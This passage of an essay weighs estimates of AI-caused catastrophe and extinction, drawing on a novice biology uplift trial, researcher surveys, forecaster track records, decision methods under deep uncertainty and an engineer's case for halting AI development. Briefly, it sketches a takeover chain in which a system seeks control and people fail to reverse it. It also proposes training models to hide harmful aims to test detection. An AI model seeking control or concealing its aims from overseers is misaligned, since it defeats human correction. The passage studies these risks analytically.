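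If that range applied to the success rate in the terrorism example, the 20 deaths a year without AI would become 15 to 52. That is wide, but much narrower than the range of opinion on human extinction.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also out of date. GPT-5 became available partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Participants struggled with the DNA task partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make far fewer such errors. Users may also have become better at working with models. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

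The trial was also easier than a real attack in other ways. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. All of them were novices, so the trial gives little evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

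In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had forecast much higher success rates, with 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group finishing. A company that had used those forecasts in its risk register would have overrated the danger from beginners in mid-2025.

### What AI researchers and forecasters estimate

No trial can show how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so people ask experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Not all respondents saw the same version of the question. "Extinction" below also includes "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

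| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction | 661 | **10%** | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the wording evidently affected the estimates. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw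 the odds of some other rare events.

The medians also don't show how much the researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. That range covers all five likelihood columns of the British risk register, though the register's likelihoods are for much shorter periods.

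Only 15% of the people contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate the field's concern. Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague to avoid this and found no sign of a large bias, but people could still decline after reading the questions, as Dietterich did.

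More recent estimates are just as hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put that chance at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 0.08% and 2% if progress is slow. The MIT survey's higher figures for 2030 aren't comparable, because a million deaths were enough to count as a catastrophe in that survey, compared with about 800 million in this one.

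In a smaller exercise, the institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI work through the question together. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a roughly 170-fold difference.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several higher estimates from people inside AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These three estimates would need to cover the same period and conditions before they could go in one column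 of a risk register.

AI models' estimates vary far less than people's. Kauk put the first survey question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers probably reflect published human estimates, since 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. SaferAI used Claude in place of human experts in eight of its nine cyberattack models. Doing the same for extinction risk may produce a range that is much too narrow.

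### Whether the forecasters are any good

A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the events they call 10% likely, about 10% happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which nobody has for human extinction. The best available substitute is to check how well the people who forecast extinction have predicted other events whose outcomes are now known.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known answers so far. The forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Across four AI milestones, superforecasters gave the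 actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than an individual's forecast, so the survey medians deserve some attention. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy also had no clear relationship with people's views on existential risk, so we can't use the track record to decide whether to trust the worried or the unworried.

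Forecasts of AI progress over one year can be quite good, but predicting whether that progress will lead to a catastrophe is a different task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of those forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so their concern evidently didn't prevent accurate benchmark forecasts.

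Forecasters overestimated how well beginners using AI would do in the novice trial, while those in the 2022 tournament underestimated how well AI itself would do. No single correction, such as doubling every estimate, would fix both errors.

Waiting also teaches very little. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% and another puts it at 10%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the observer's confidence in the first forecaster should rise only from 50% to about 52%:

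0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) = 52.4%

### The case for stating a number anyway

Supporters of quantified models accept most of this. Touzet and colleagues expect deep uncertainty to continue for as long as developers train AI models instead of designing their parts, because nobody has a blueprint from which to predict a model's behaviour. They propose publishing the uncertainty with each estimate, revising estimates as test results and incidents come in, and using experts whose calibration has been checked. Checking calibration is a weaker safeguard for estimates of extinction than of cybercrime, because neither side in the 2022 tournament was more accurate on short-term questions.

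Breaking an estimate into steps doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement either. Suppose an AI takeover requires a system that seeks control, an opportunity, a successful attempt and a failure by people to reverse it. Someone who considers each step 10% likely, given the ones before, gets a total of 0.01%, while someone who considers each 90% likely gets 66%. Their totals are still far apart, but they can now see whether they disagree about the system's aims or about people's ability to stop it, and they might be able to test the latter.

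Koessler and colleagues point out that part of the uncertainty comes from information being split between AI companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on attackers and on weak points in society. A joint estimate could be better than either side's own. They also suggest having a different assessor estimate each step, which would make it harder for a company to arrive at a conveniently low total.

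If an estimate exceeded a limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the estimate alone wouldn't block a release. This is sensible for estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 100, but it also makes them easier to ignore.

### Deciding without a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on these estimates at all. Their article in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describes the process of producing them as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Insurers can count past car crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. An estimate of extinction from AI has no such record or reliable theory behind it, and giving a figure like "7%" makes it look better supported than it is.

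They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader of the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make things worse. This is a good reply, because choosing only policies that are worthwhile at negligible risk would rule out expensive precautions, which amounts to treating the risk as low.

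Safety margins are an older way to act without estimating a probability. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 100 tonnes might design it for 300, without calculating the chance of collapse. AI companies do something similar when they set an alert below a dangerous level of capability. The size of this margin is hard to choose because nobody knows how a much more capable AI system would behave, whereas engineers know how steel behaves under three times the load.

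Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for problems with deep uncertainty, such as long-term water planning. Analysts start with the available options and test each one against many possible futures, often thousands, without first deciding how likely each future is. They find the conditions under which each option fails, then look for one that does acceptably well across most of the futures. They use probabilities only at the end, if at all, to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

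Suppose a regulator is choosing among three options for a new AI model and considers two possible worlds. The invented figures are benefits minus harms, in billions of dollars.

| Option | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Release to vetted users | 7 | −5 | **5** |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same world. Vetted release has the smallest worst-case regret, so a cautious regulator could choose it without knowing the probability of danger. It also has the highest average result for any probability of danger between about 0.3% and 58%, so someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both favor vetted release.

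The method does not always produce agreement. If the safeguards for vetted users mostly fail and the loss in the dangerous world is $500 billion instead of $5 billion, vetted release is the best option on average only when the probability of the dangerous world is between about 0.6% and 1.4%. People who put that probability at 1% and 20% would again disagree about what to do. The regulator also had to make a rough judgement of likelihood when it decided that a dangerous model was plausible enough to include, just as governments do when they leave out alien invasions.

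### The refinery engineer's case for a halt

The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI thinks existing estimates are good enough to decide whether a halt is needed. Refinery assessors only need to put a risk in the right tenfold band, and the engineer argues that almost any plausible band for human extinction would require a halt. The engineer believes extinction is extremely likely if developers build superintelligence, but uses the survey median of 5–10% for the sake of argument.

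| Case | Probability | Period | Who could die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Compton's limit for the atomic bomb | 3 in 1 million | One decision | Everyone |
| Highest risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts from one source | About 1 in 10,000 | A year | One person |
| NASA's limit for crewed spaceflight | 1 in 270 | A mission | The crew |
| Survey median for AI | 5–10% | Varies with the question | Everyone |

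Compton was a physicist on the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he decided he would leave the project if the probability was above three in a million. A 5% risk is almost 17,000 times that limit. Compton's colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate the probability, which AI researchers can't do for an AI catastrophe.

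NASA accepts a much higher risk than a refinery does, and the engineer puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1%. But astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it. A refinery might shut down the whole plant over a risk in the worst band that nobody can reduce, even temporarily. The engineer thinks AI passed the "halt, melt, and catch fire" stage long ago.

The engineer lists several reasons to treat the comparison with caution. The survey figure is for the whole field, not for one project in one year. The comparison leaves out the benefits of AI and the future lives that AI could improve or prevent. The refinery figures are also very approximate.

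The first of these caveats matters a lot. Spread evenly, a 5% risk over 100 years is about 0.05% a year. If ten equally risky projects shared it, each would carry about 51 in a million a year, or 17 times Compton's limit. But if the sceptical group's 0.12% by 2100 were divided in the same way, each project would carry about 1.6 in a million a year, roughly half the limit. Dividing the risk also makes each company's activity look safer than the total risk would suggest. Even on the sceptics' figure, the total would be 400 times what Compton would accept for one decision.

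Benefits could also change the conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. If that gap lasted for 50 years, rapid progress would save about 58 million lives. The same panel's estimates imply that rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. If the catastrophe killed 800 million people, the minimum to count as one, that added risk would equal 64 million expected deaths.

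These totals are surprisingly close, but they are inconclusive. Subtracting medians is crude, and the lives saved come from only three diseases. The experts also expect life expectancy for Americans born in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. However, a catastrophe could kill far more than 800 million people, and extinction would also prevent all future generations.

Rivals' conduct is another complication. Shutting down a refinery makes its neighbours safer, but a pause by one AI company may not make anyone safer. This was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Koessler and colleagues say a company may consider a competitor's likely release, but they warn that if each company counts its rivals' expected systems as part of the baseline, all of them can justify being reckless. The engineer wants an international agreement not to build superintelligence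 until people know how to do it safely, which would partly answer the objection about rivals.

The engineer roughly guesses that such a ban would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, the best case would be 50 in a million, which still exceeds Compton's limit. The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published a comparable estimate of the risk remaining after its own safeguards.

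### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

The simplest improvement would be a larger novice trial with current models. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. A second trial with trained biologists would cover the people more likely to succeed. Records of attempted misuse and near misses would help estimate the number of attempts, which no laboratory trial can measure.

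For systems that might seek control, researchers could train some models to conceal a harmful aim and measure how often independent teams find it. This would give a detection rate for deliberately trained cases, though a model that developed such an aim on its own might hide it better.

Even strong evidence may leave people with very different estimates. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. Someone who started at 20% should move to about 71%, and someone who started at 0.12% to about 1.2%. If the finding were instead ten times as likely in a safe world, their estimates should fall to about 2.4% and 0.012%. For such findings to count as evidence, both groups would have to write down in advance which results they expect and how surprised they would be by the alternatives. The next questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in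 2030.
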